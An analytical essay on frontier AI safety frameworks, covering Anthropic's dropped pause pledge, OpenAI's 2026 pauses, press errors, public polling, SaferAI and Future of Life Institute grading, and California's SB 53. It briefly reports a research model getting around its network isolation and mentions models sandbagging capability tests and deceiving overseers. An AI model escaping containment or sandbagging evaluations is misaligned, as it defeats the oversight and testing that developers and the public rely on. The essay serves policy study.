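Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had "dropped its pledge to pause". It described the old policy as a "binary trigger" under which Anthropic would stop training once AI reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that AI would be safe. It quoted an executive who had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

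The report was right about the pledge but made it sound stricter than it was. Anthropic had promised to keep risk at an acceptable level, which is a much lower standard than certainty. The trigger for a pause wasn't quite binary either, because Anthropic could use interim measures instead.

Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic had reversed its starting point for future safeguards, which the news report didn't mention. Anthropic previously started with strong safeguards that it could weaken if competitors didn't keep up. It now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The safeguards already in use did not change.

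Their first reaction was negative, and they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under a pause commitment, such a release would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and a report in which the company acknowledges a high risk but justifies the release won't attract the same scrutiny. They became more positive because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, they value the new reports and the roadmap, and they would rather a company admit its limits than maintain a commitment it won't follow.

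They also argue that if Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the footnote, it would have had an incentive to claim that its own model added little risk. But that incentive remains under version 3.0, because Anthropic can still use the same argument to justify going ahead. Version 3.0 adds requirements that Anthropic explain its reasoning publicly and, where the argument is decisive, get approval from the board and the Trust.

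### The pauses of 2026

Within months of the change, OpenAI paused some of its work. Its reasons matter because Karnofsky had written that he didn't believe a policy like this would make any frontier company unilaterally slow down significantly.

OpenAI's framework provided a basis for slowing work on Astra in August, because its rules for Critical models already apply during development. But OpenAI stopped only some of the work and said its new approach went beyond the framework, so the framework explains the slowdown better than it explains which work stopped.

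The halts in OpenAI's framework depend on how capable a model is, but the 11-day halt in September followed an incident in which a research model got around its network isolation. It also extended to models that hadn't caused the incident. OpenAI may have had good reason to think its safeguards for Critical models had failed too, but the breadth of the halt looks like a choice made outside the framework. Under Anthropic's current policy, a similar halt would also be a choice unless one of the scenarios in the appendix applied.

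These pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its most important work when it is alarmed enough, whether or not a rule requires it. They are weak evidence against Anthropic's collective action argument, because they lasted days or weeks and Karnofsky was worried about pauses that might last years. They also don't show that a written commitment is unnecessary, because OpenAI decided when the September halt would end, and outsiders had no published condition by which to judge that decision.

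### Which readings the old text supports

People who believed that Anthropic had committed to pausing were right. Karnofsky calls the old commitments "implied", which describes the 2023 announcement better than the policy. Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause" in 2023, and in 2025 it still wrote that it would pause training in a defined situation.

In version 1.0, from 2023, the promise held almost regardless of what competitors did, since only an extreme emergency could loosen it. Karnofsky's statement that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if others didn't match them is therefore too strong for that version. It is accurate from October 2024, when the footnote made the promise conditional, though someone who read only the opening summary would have missed the change. Anthropic seems to have overlooked it too, since version 3.0 describes the previous policy as applying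 "without regard to" whether other developers would do the same.

When Anthropic changed the policy in February 2026, it relied on its general power to amend it, not on the footnote. The footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards once a competitor was creating a serious danger, and Anthropic said that no such situation had arisen.

The old text did not support the belief that Anthropic's promise was permanent, so anyone who believed this was relying on something else, such as what employees said about it. Every version of the policy allowed amendments, and none of the amendment provisions ruled out a weaker policy. Readers did have some reason to expect smaller changes, because the "course corrections" that Anthropic described in 2023 were to its safety levels and measures, and it repeated the central promise in three later versions.

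## How the press and the public read the frameworks

The argument over Anthropic's promise to pause took place mainly among people who follow AI policy closely. There is much less evidence about how everyone else reads the frameworks. No pollster appears to have asked the public whether they have heard of frontier AI safety frameworks or what they think the frameworks promise, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether having a framework makes people trust a company more.

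The closest survey is about an earlier set of promises, the voluntary commitments to develop AI safely, securely and transparently that Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies agreed with the White House in July 2023. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 US adults online on July 24. According to its *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023), 32% were familiar with the news. Among the 15% who had used an AI chat or text program in the past month, 63% were.

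Among respondents, 48% trusted the companies to uphold their commitment to developing AI responsibly and 42% did not, but 71% wanted Congress to turn the commitments into law. At least 19% must therefore have trusted the companies and still wanted a law.

Another poll from the same week had much less favorable results. In Ipsos' *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023), an "overwhelming majority" did not trust AI developers to act responsibly. Mentioning a commitment may have raised trust in the other poll, but the questions differed in other ways too, and a person can expect a company to keep a particular promise without trusting it in general. To test the effect, researchers would have to show a framework to a random half of the respondents and then ask everyone the same question.

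### How many people could know about the frameworks

Surveys of name recognition put a rough upper limit on how many people know what a company's framework says. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,187 registered US voters, of whom 74% had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI. Someone who has never heard of Anthropic is unlikely to know what its Responsible Scaling Policy promises, so most voters probably don't. The true share is likely to be far smaller than 47%, because recognising a name on a list is easier than knowing about a policy document. This method gives no useful limit for Google's framework, since 96% of voters had heard of Google.

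Many Americans heard little about even a prominent dispute over a company's limits on its technology. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey from the technology policy think tank ITIF, found that 56% of Americans had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the February 2026 clash between Anthropic and the US Department of War, while 12% had heard a lot. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy that same month, and probably no more people noticed that change.

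Many people also decline to judge when pollsters ask. In June 2026, Verasight asked 1,690 US adults whether they trusted Anthropic or the US government more to determine whether a model was safe (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). Of these, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle got a similar result in spring 2025 when they asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "None of the above" (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026).

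### What surveys of trust can and can't show

People who have an opinion mostly distrust AI companies. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed. By comparison, 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought AI companies had proposed regulations for their industry mainly to benefit themselves, and 9% thought they had done so mainly to protect the public.

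The US public also prefers binding rules. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, asked people to choose between pairs of approaches. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models over voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards over company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Support for required review was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 50%.

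None of these figures measures what people think of an actual framework. A voter who prefers government standards might think OpenAI's framework is excellent but want it backed by law, or might not know the framework exists. Verasight asked about the regulations companies propose, not the rules they set for themselves.

Anthropic's survey suggests why people might misunderstand a framework's scope. In it, 64% of respondents worried about job loss, 56% about becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. More people worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no thresholds for job loss or mental dependence, and only Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation comes close to covering misinformation. Someone who assumes that a company's safety framework covers the dangers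 most people worry about would be wrong about at least two of these three.

Related experiments give some idea of how a published commitment might affect people. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) tested seals that certify an AI system as trustworthy. The seals generally had no effect on trust, but trust rose among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. A company issues its own framework, so a framework may do little to reassure people who already distrust the company. However, a seal is much simpler than a framework, and the evidence on AI labels in general is mixed.

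A voluntary commitment could also affect politics without making anyone trust the company. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voluntary environmental programmes with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

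If AI frameworks work the same way, they could reduce demand for laws among people who know only that the frameworks exist. Large majorities in the 2026 surveys still want binding rules, so any such effect has been limited so far. But the surveys can't show how many people would want binding rules if no company had published a framework.

### Thinking that a framework covers a risk it leaves out

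People who know anything about a framework have probably learned it from the news. Seven news reports on OpenAI's framework and the team behind it illustrate three mistakes. Readers may think the framework covers a risk it leaves out, think the company ignores a risk because the framework leaves it out, or mistake a threshold result for a general safety rating. The reports are not a representative sample, so they don't show how common each mistake is.

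Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) contains the clearest factual error. It listed "harmful persuasion" as one of four risk areas in the Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework sixteen months earlier.

Help Net Security's article seems to combine OpenAI's current framework with one item from the 2023 version, which tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and a single category for chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The other three areas in the article match the 2025 list, so an outdated copy alone doesn't explain the mistake. A reporter could also easily have produced the same list by confusing the framework with OpenAI's compliance framework, which lists "harmful manipulation".

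The mistake matters because the article also said that models must undergo safety evaluations before deployment. A reader would reasonably conclude that OpenAI had to test Astra's persuasiveness before release, though its Preparedness Framework did not require this. The rest of the article was more careful, explaining that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical and that the assessment was preliminary.

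Reports can also make a framework seem broader than it is without containing a factual error. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a "head of preparedness", and four outlets covered the vacancy: Fortune (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*), Engadget (*OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness*), The Decoder (*OpenAI seeks new "Head of Preparedness" for AI risks*), and SiliconANGLE (*OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows*, 2025).

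| Report | How it described the risks |
|---|---|
| Rogelberg | Harms "like user mental health and cybersecurity" |
| Engadget | Potential harms and abuse of OpenAI's models, with lawsuits over users' mental health as background |
| The Decoder | "cyberattacks and mental health" |
| SiliconANGLE | Misuse, cybersecurity threats and "other impacts" |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had himself written in his post about the job that the world had seen a "preview" of AI's effects on mental health in 2025. But when he described the work to potential applicants, he mentioned cybersecurity, biological capabilities and systems that can improve themselves. These are the only three Tracked Categories in OpenAI's framework.

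The outlets reported accurately what Altman said, and the new head of preparedness may well work on more than the framework. But Engadget and SiliconANGLE also reported, based on the job listing, that this person would carry out the Preparedness Framework, so readers could easily conclude that the framework sets a threshold for harm to mental health.

SiliconANGLE made the framework's scope sound even broader by writing that it deals with capabilities that could create "new or severe risks". The framework's phrase is "new risks of severe harm". SiliconANGLE's wording would include every new risk, however small.

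### Thinking that a company ignores what its framework leaves out

OpenAI faced several wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August. According to Rogelberg, the plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged users' delusions, and they linked some users' suicides to their conversations with it. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT.

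The Preparedness Framework is a poor standard for judging OpenAI's conduct in these cases. A wrongful-death claim concerns one person's death, which is far below the framework's threshold for severe harm. Whether OpenAI followed the framework's rules, such as those on cybersecurity, doesn't show whether it treated a vulnerable user carelessly.

OpenAI responded to the problem mainly through its products. In August 2025, it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safety features could "degrade" over long conversations. It later changed how ChatGPT responds in sensitive conversations, made crisis hotlines easier to reach, set up an eight-person council on users' wellbeing, and funded research on AI and mental health. Paoli (2025), in *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products*, reports that Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, led the work.

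Someone who read only the framework would miss these measures and might think OpenAI had no plan for users in distress. But as Rogelberg describes them, none of the measures commits OpenAI to holding back a model that does badly with distressed users. The framework would do so if mental health were a Tracked Category.

The sexualised images that people made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, in January 2026 are a similar case. The harm to the people pictured is serious, but most frontier frameworks are written for mass-casualty events. Few people probably judged xAI by its framework anyway, since only 15% of voters told Alvarez and colleagues two months later that they had heard of the company. Some of the others may have known Grok without knowing who makes it, but they would have been even less likely to know about xAI's safety documents.

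Headlines can lead readers to believe that a company has stopped caring about a risk. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, Fortune reported in its headline that the company "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". Goldman and Kahn (2025) were more precise in the second paragraph of the article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, where they explained that OpenAI would now handle these dangers through its other policies.

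The experts Goldman and Kahn interviewed read the change differently. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a problem for society and regulators, or deal with it in its other guidelines. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, found it reasonable to rely on the terms of service because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, objected that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children.

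Radsch's objection is partly a disagreement about what a framework is for. A danger to particular children would not meet OpenAI's criteria, however grave it was for them, so her concern is better evidence that OpenAI needs strong rules outside the framework than that it misapplied those criteria.

Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that "downgrading deception" in OpenAI's update was a mistake. He meant AI's power to mislead the public. A reader who thought he meant models deceiving their overseers would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had dropped that risk, which the same update added under a new Research Category called Undermining Safeguards.

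### Mistaking a threshold result for a safety rating

In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach "high" levels of cybersecurity capability. One model had scored 27% in a hacking exercise in August, and a newer one scored 76% in November. Axios ran the story under the headline *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

The headline presented a precaution as a likelihood and replaced "capability" with "risk". High capability describes what a model could help someone do. The risk also depends on who can use the model and how well the safeguards work. Two models with the same High rating could pose very different risks, for example if only vetted security teams could use one and anyone could download the other. Axios quoted OpenAI's wording in the story, so a reader who went past the headline could have noticed the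 difference.

OpenAI is partly responsible for the confusion. Its 2023 scale rated risk, from "low", which meant that a category was not yet a significant problem, to "critical", the maximal level of concern. The 2025 framework used High and Critical for levels of capability instead, but OpenAI's announcement of it still referred to a rival releasing a "high-risk system".

The change also makes it hard to compare the two versions. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, although it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The old limit applied to a model's risk after OpenAI had added safeguards, while the new High level describes a model's capability before safeguards. The same model could therefore be Medium under the old system and High under the new one, so releasing a High model would not necessarily mean accepting more risk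 than before.

A low rating is just as easy to misread, because a model rated below High in all three Tracked Categories may still give unsound medical advice, treat people unfairly or reinforce a user's delusions.

The absence of a result is even harder to interpret. Goldman and Kahn noted that OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful new models. Customers who saw no warning about GPT-4.1 could not tell whether OpenAI had tested it and found little danger or had not run the tests.

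## How researchers and critics grade the frameworks

Several groups grade the frameworks, which lets journalists, investors and lawmakers compare companies without reading all twelve and working out what each one leaves out. Graders first have to decide whether a company should lose marks for a risk it never claimed to cover.

The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

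### Where the 65 criteria come from

The criteria come from a 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues, who adapted practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Three people worked on both the proposal and the grading study, so SaferAI's researchers helped write the criteria and apply them.

A company that fully met the standard would first state how much risk it accepts, for example a chance of less than 1% a year of causing more than $500 million in damage. It would then choose a measurable sign that a model has become dangerous and a measurable target for the safeguards such a model needs, such as stopping more than 99% of attempts to get around them. Finally, it would show that a model whose safeguards meet this target stays within the accepted risk.

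No company does all this. OpenAI scored 10% on quantifying the risk it accepts, because it defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but doesn't say what probability of such harm would be acceptable.

The researchers gave 0% for a practice a company doesn't mention and 100% for one it describes to the highest standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, another scored the fourth, governance, and two more checked the results. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company or reader can see exactly which judgments they disagree with.

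The four groups, which the study calls dimensions, each count for a quarter of the total.

| Dimension | What the criteria look for | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, ways to find new ones, and how each could cause harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company accepts, and the thresholds that follow | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
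| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and continued monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks, and what the company discloses | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The last column shows that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that companies could do much better without inventing new practices. The gap is widest in governance, where other industries have long experience. For example, only G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, described a dedicated committee of managers for AI risk.

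Some of these practices may be easier to promise than to carry out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. A company with less capable models may never have to act on an ambitious promise. The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

### What the study found missing

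None of the twelve companies committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. OpenAI had previously done so in its 2023 framework, where it promised a dedicated programme to find new categories of risk and wrote that its list was almost certainly incomplete.

Measures against losing control of a model were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%. Companies mostly described research they planned to do. An outsider can't judge from these plans whether a company is ready, though they may be an honest account of an unsolved problem.

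Stelling and colleagues also found that some texts had become vaguer. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind cited doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration. In version 3.0, it referred only to "historical rates" and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". In its August 2025 revision, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several statements about its own actions.

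The researchers acknowledge that a company can do more even if it writes less. But they criticize Google and xAI for not explaining these changes, because readers can't tell whether the companies learned something or lowered their standards. They contrast this with Anthropic's long public explanation of version 3.0. That version came out too late to be scored, so Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2, which still contained the promise to pause.

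### What a missing risk costs

Meta's first framework shows how much a narrow scope affects the score. SaferAI's researchers look for four risk areas, and the framework left out two of them: harmful manipulation and loss of control, which includes automated AI research. It covered the third area, cyberattacks, but only part of the fourth, addressing chemical and biological weapons but not radiological or nuclear ones.

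Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) contains an earlier set of scores on the same criteria, along with their weights. One criterion gives equal weight to how well a company covers known risks and whether it justifies what it leaves out. Meta got 25% for coverage and 0% for justification, so it scored 13% on the criterion after rounding. Google DeepMind also got 25% for coverage but got 10% for justification, so it scored 18%.

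Coverage counts for half of the broader criterion. That criterion counts for 40% of risk identification, which counts for 25% of the total. Coverage is therefore worth 5 percentage points of the total (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25). Meta earned 1.25 of those points and lost the other 3.75.

Meta's total in the later study was 21%. If its coverage score hadn't changed since the earlier study, full marks for coverage would have raised the total to about 25%. On the earlier scores, Meta could have gained more, 5 points, by properly explaining its exclusions, without covering any more risks.

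The missing areas probably also lowered Meta's scores elsewhere. Several criteria concern safeguards against loss of control, for example, and a framework that doesn't cover that risk can hardly score well on them.

The graders' judgment can matter nearly as much. Meta's overall score for risk identification fell from 33% in the earlier table to 23% in the later study, which lowered its total by about 2.5 points. Stelling and colleagues list only xAI and Google DeepMind as updating their frameworks during the analysis, so they seem to have judged the same Meta text more harshly the second time.

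Meta has since replaced that text with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, which adds loss of control to the original areas. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to the current scope of Meta's framework.

### Two other yardsticks

An earlier proposal, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), appeared when only four companies had published frameworks. It has seven criteria, 21 indicators that make the criteria more specific, and grades from A for "gold standard" to F for "substandard". The researchers didn't grade any company, but suggested that others could use the rubric in surveys of outside experts, in workshops where experts discuss and then revise their grades, or in audits with access to confidential information.

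Credibility, one of the seven criteria, concerns how likely a framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it. A narrow framework could earn an A for credibility if there were good evidence that its thresholds and safeguards would work. It could still do badly on another criterion, robustness, which covers safety margins and allowance for unforeseen dangers. The rubric doesn't assign weights to the criteria, so it doesn't settle how much a missing risk should count.

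The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. "Safety Frameworks" is only one of these domains, which also include current harms, governance and preparation for existential risk (threats to humanity's survival).

Seven outside experts graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged their grades in each domain and then averaged the domains. For the frameworks domain, it used SaferAI's categories and some of SaferAI's evidence, but its own panel did the grading. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, so nobody can calculate how much a missing risk lowered a company's grade.

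Some indicators also reflect the institute's own aims. Companies get credit for answering its survey, for example, and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely.

### Why the rankings differ

The table compares the five companies that appear in both assessments and have published frameworks.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, total | Future of Life Institute, frameworks only | Future of Life Institute, overall |
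|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Meta scores narrowly higher than Google DeepMind in the first column and lower in the others. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta described more concretely how a model could lead to a catastrophe and promised more detailed monitoring after release, while Google relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other graders also give credit for safety research and reports on individual models, areas where Google does better.

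The difference between Meta and Google in the first column is too small to mean much. Raising a company's coverage score by one step, from 25% to 50%, adds 1.25 points to its total, more than the gap between the two companies. The two assessments also cover different versions. The institute collected evidence until June 2026, by which time Google had expanded its framework.

The overall letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C with a score of 2.28, though 2.3 would have earned a C+.

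xAI's position depends most on what the graders are measuring. Its framework scored close to the median in the SaferAI study, partly because it describes step by step how someone might use AI to make a biological weapon. The institute's panel failed the company as a whole, and its report found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

### Marks for a document and marks for a company

The SaferAI researchers graded only what companies had written in their frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (July 2025) reported an earlier round of their scores as a finding about the companies' practices. The article explained that SaferAI had reviewed documents, but its headline and opening sentence were about what companies do.

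SaferAI's scale can lead readers to mistake its scores for measures of implementation. A score of 75% means that "implementation appears thorough", and 100% means that it is exemplary, but the researchers could not observe implementation. They warn in the same study that a company may do more or less than it publishes.

xAI did less. It had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which companies usually publish them. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published the following month, no longer contained those thresholds. A grader who read only the final text would see vague thresholds but not that a model had already passed the specific ones.

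A company can also gain marks by describing ordinary precautions at length. Amazon got the highest score for security measures, 74%, after writing nearly three pages about them and naming its encryption standards. Other companies may protect their models just as well but describe their measures in less detail.

The Future of Life Institute comes closer to grading companies, since its panel also considered test results, incidents, lawsuits and whistleblowing. Its grades for frameworks also depend on more than the documents, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- without having published a framework. The institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

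The institute still depends mostly on what companies disclose, and it assumes that their official reports are true. For example, it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish enough about it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out to business readers that the grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs.

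A single letter grade can also hide a change that matters more than the grade. The panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their commitments to pause, a finding Axios used as its headline in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic's framework still got the highest grade of the nine.

### The comparison with older industries

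SaferAI mainly criticizes the frameworks for lacking what a bank or nuclear operator would take for granted, such as a stated limit on acceptable risk and someone independent to challenge the managers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) similarly points out that companies often don't explain how they define risk, why they chose a threshold, or what a test result implies about the likelihood of harm.

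One reply is that these industries learned from decades of accidents and operating records, which frontier AI companies don't have. Stelling and colleagues accept this and call their standard aspirational. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore measures it against an ideal, rather than against what anyone could reasonably expect.

This reply works better for some criteria than for others. Companies understandably score badly on quantifying risk, because nobody knows how to calculate the yearly probability that a model will help cause a pandemic. But a company doesn't need new science to appoint a risk officer or let an internal auditor examine its decisions. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit.

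Another reply is that vague wording lets companies learn. A company that commits too early to a particular test or safeguard may have to keep using it after finding something better. Stelling and colleagues think current frameworks are better suited to this kind of internal experimentation than to helping outsiders hold a company to its commitments. The low scores are more damaging for a framework meant to provide that outside accountability.

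### The charge of false confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, is a more radical criticism. They wrote it for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, though the series presents its authors' own views. They believe that building superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely lead to disaster.

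They compare developing frontier AI to walking through a minefield. A sensible person would avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for the ones they still can't detect. In their view, companies mostly attempt the first, do some of the second, and do almost none of the third.

A model may fail a capability test because of poor prompting or sandbagging, and further training might still bring out the ability. A company that treats a failed test as proof of safety is therefore mistaking a lower bound on the model's abilities for an upper bound. Collman and colleagues make this point by inserting words into the companies' own sentences, for example by adding "{we believe}" to Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are appropriate.

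Some critics want each company to estimate the total risk it imposes on society, including the risk from dangers it hasn't thought of, and to stop if the risk exceeds the benefits. They note that NASA often publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. They suspect that AI companies avoid publishing such estimates because honest figures would frighten investors and lawmakers.

One objection is that the numbers would be guesses, because there are no past superintelligences to study in the way NASA can study past flights and test components. Collman and colleagues reply that a published guess is still useful because other people can criticise it and ask for a better one. If a company published an estimate of 5%, the public would at least know that the company was willing to take a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe. The danger is that an estimate of 0.1%, based on equally little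 evidence, could reassure people more than a framework with no number.

Collman and colleagues' criticism also depends on how much a framework claims to cover. They argue that companies assume any risk missing from a framework is small enough to ignore. Their best evidence is a passage in Anthropic's March 2025 policy, in which the company promised to make a "compelling case" that it had overlooked no threat model carrying substantial risk. Their counterexample is extremely persuasive AI, which Anthropic acknowledged as a risk in the same document but left out of its commitments.

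However, the passage begins "For each capability threshold", so Anthropic may have been promising only to look for every serious route to the dangers it had already listed, such as biological weapons. On that reading, persuasion isn't a counterexample. The wording allows either interpretation, and Anthropic could have prevented the confusion by restating the limit.

The criticism is weaker against the current policy, in which Anthropic writes that its list of risks isn't comprehensive. But admitting that the list leaves out some risks doesn't show that those risks are small. The point about capability tests applies even to a framework that covers only one risk.

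### The harms already happening

Other critics worry that frameworks draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Courtney Radsch of Brookings came close to this view when she objected that persuasive AI could devastate an individual child, whatever its effect on society. Part of the concern is that a company's leaders have limited time. If a framework reserves their attention and its strictest rules for possible catastrophes, people whom chatbots are harming now may get weaker protection.

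The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, for example, criticised Anthropic for its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The institute writes that the strike reportedly killed around 120 children, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the company's system. Whatever part the system played, a death toll of that size is far below OpenAI's bar for severe harm, and none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers helping to choose military targets.

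Companies answer that they have other policies for such matters, and that a short list keeps attention on the most serious risks. Anthropic, for instance, has limits on military use, which cover autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Minab case is therefore a better reason to examine those limits than to add a risk category to its framework.

The institute's grades don't show companies with strong frameworks doing worse on current harms, which might be expected if frameworks drew effort away from those harms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three highest grades in both categories. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no frameworks, each got a C- for current harms, while Meta and xAI, which do have them, got a D- and an F.

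Nine companies are too few to settle the question, and well-funded companies may do better at everything. The institute also admits that its grades for current harms rely heavily on standard model tests and probably understate the problem. They don't properly capture harms such as self-harm or the loss of people's ability to think for themselves.

A company would struggle to satisfy both groups of critics with the same revision. Collman and colleagues mainly find the frameworks too weak on the catastrophic risks they are meant to control. Adding a threshold for emotional dependence on chatbots would not make OpenAI's biology tests more reliable, and a careful estimate of the chance of extinction would not help a teenager whom a chatbot was encouraging to self-harm.

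### Is it fair to mark down a narrow document?

Companies could object that SaferAI's researchers are grading them against criteria they never agreed to. If Meta set out to write about cyberattacks and biological weapons, leaving out manipulation was a choice about scope, and Meta may address manipulation elsewhere.

The objection has some merit because the researchers counted only frameworks. Their 2024 ratings used all public documents, but they changed the method because research papers and reports on individual models may describe something a company did only once, and because large companies publish more of them. Those reasons apply less well to a usage policy or to OpenAI's Model Spec, which are standing rules. OpenAI gets no credit in the study for addressing persuasion in those documents, so its coverage score is weak evidence of whether the company as a whole has neglected the risk.

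However, narrow coverage explains only a small part of the low scores. If the researchers removed the coverage criterion and rescaled the rest, Meta's total would still be about 21%. Meta lost far more marks for how it dealt with the risks it did cover. For example, it promised to reduce them to "moderate levels" without defining moderate, and it scored 10% for its description of security measures.

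Covering more kinds of risk doesn't guarantee a high score in the study. Cohere's framework came last even though, as METR points out, it isn't limited to catastrophic risks. The standard covers how a company should manage risk comprehensively, but it doesn't cover the full range of risks. SaferAI's four areas all concern very large-scale dangers, so Cohere's wider list did little for its score.

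Graders can fairly expect even the narrowest framework to explain what it leaves out and to be convincing about what it covers. They can fairly mark it down for omitting a risk only if the company presents the framework as its whole safety plan, or if they have checked that the company's other policies don't address that risk. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the previous edition, reported a persistent gap between published frameworks and what companies do. Graders can't measure that gap by reading a framework more strictly, because the evidence is in the company's tests, incidents and decisions.

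## How laws use the frameworks

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework and follow it. Graders can lower a company's mark for departing from its framework, but California's Attorney General can take the company to court. The European Union and New York have built on the same format. Lawmakers in all three places wrote their own definition of the risks a framework must cover.

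### From industry practice to state law

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went much further than SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the earlier bill would have required independent audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, and would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

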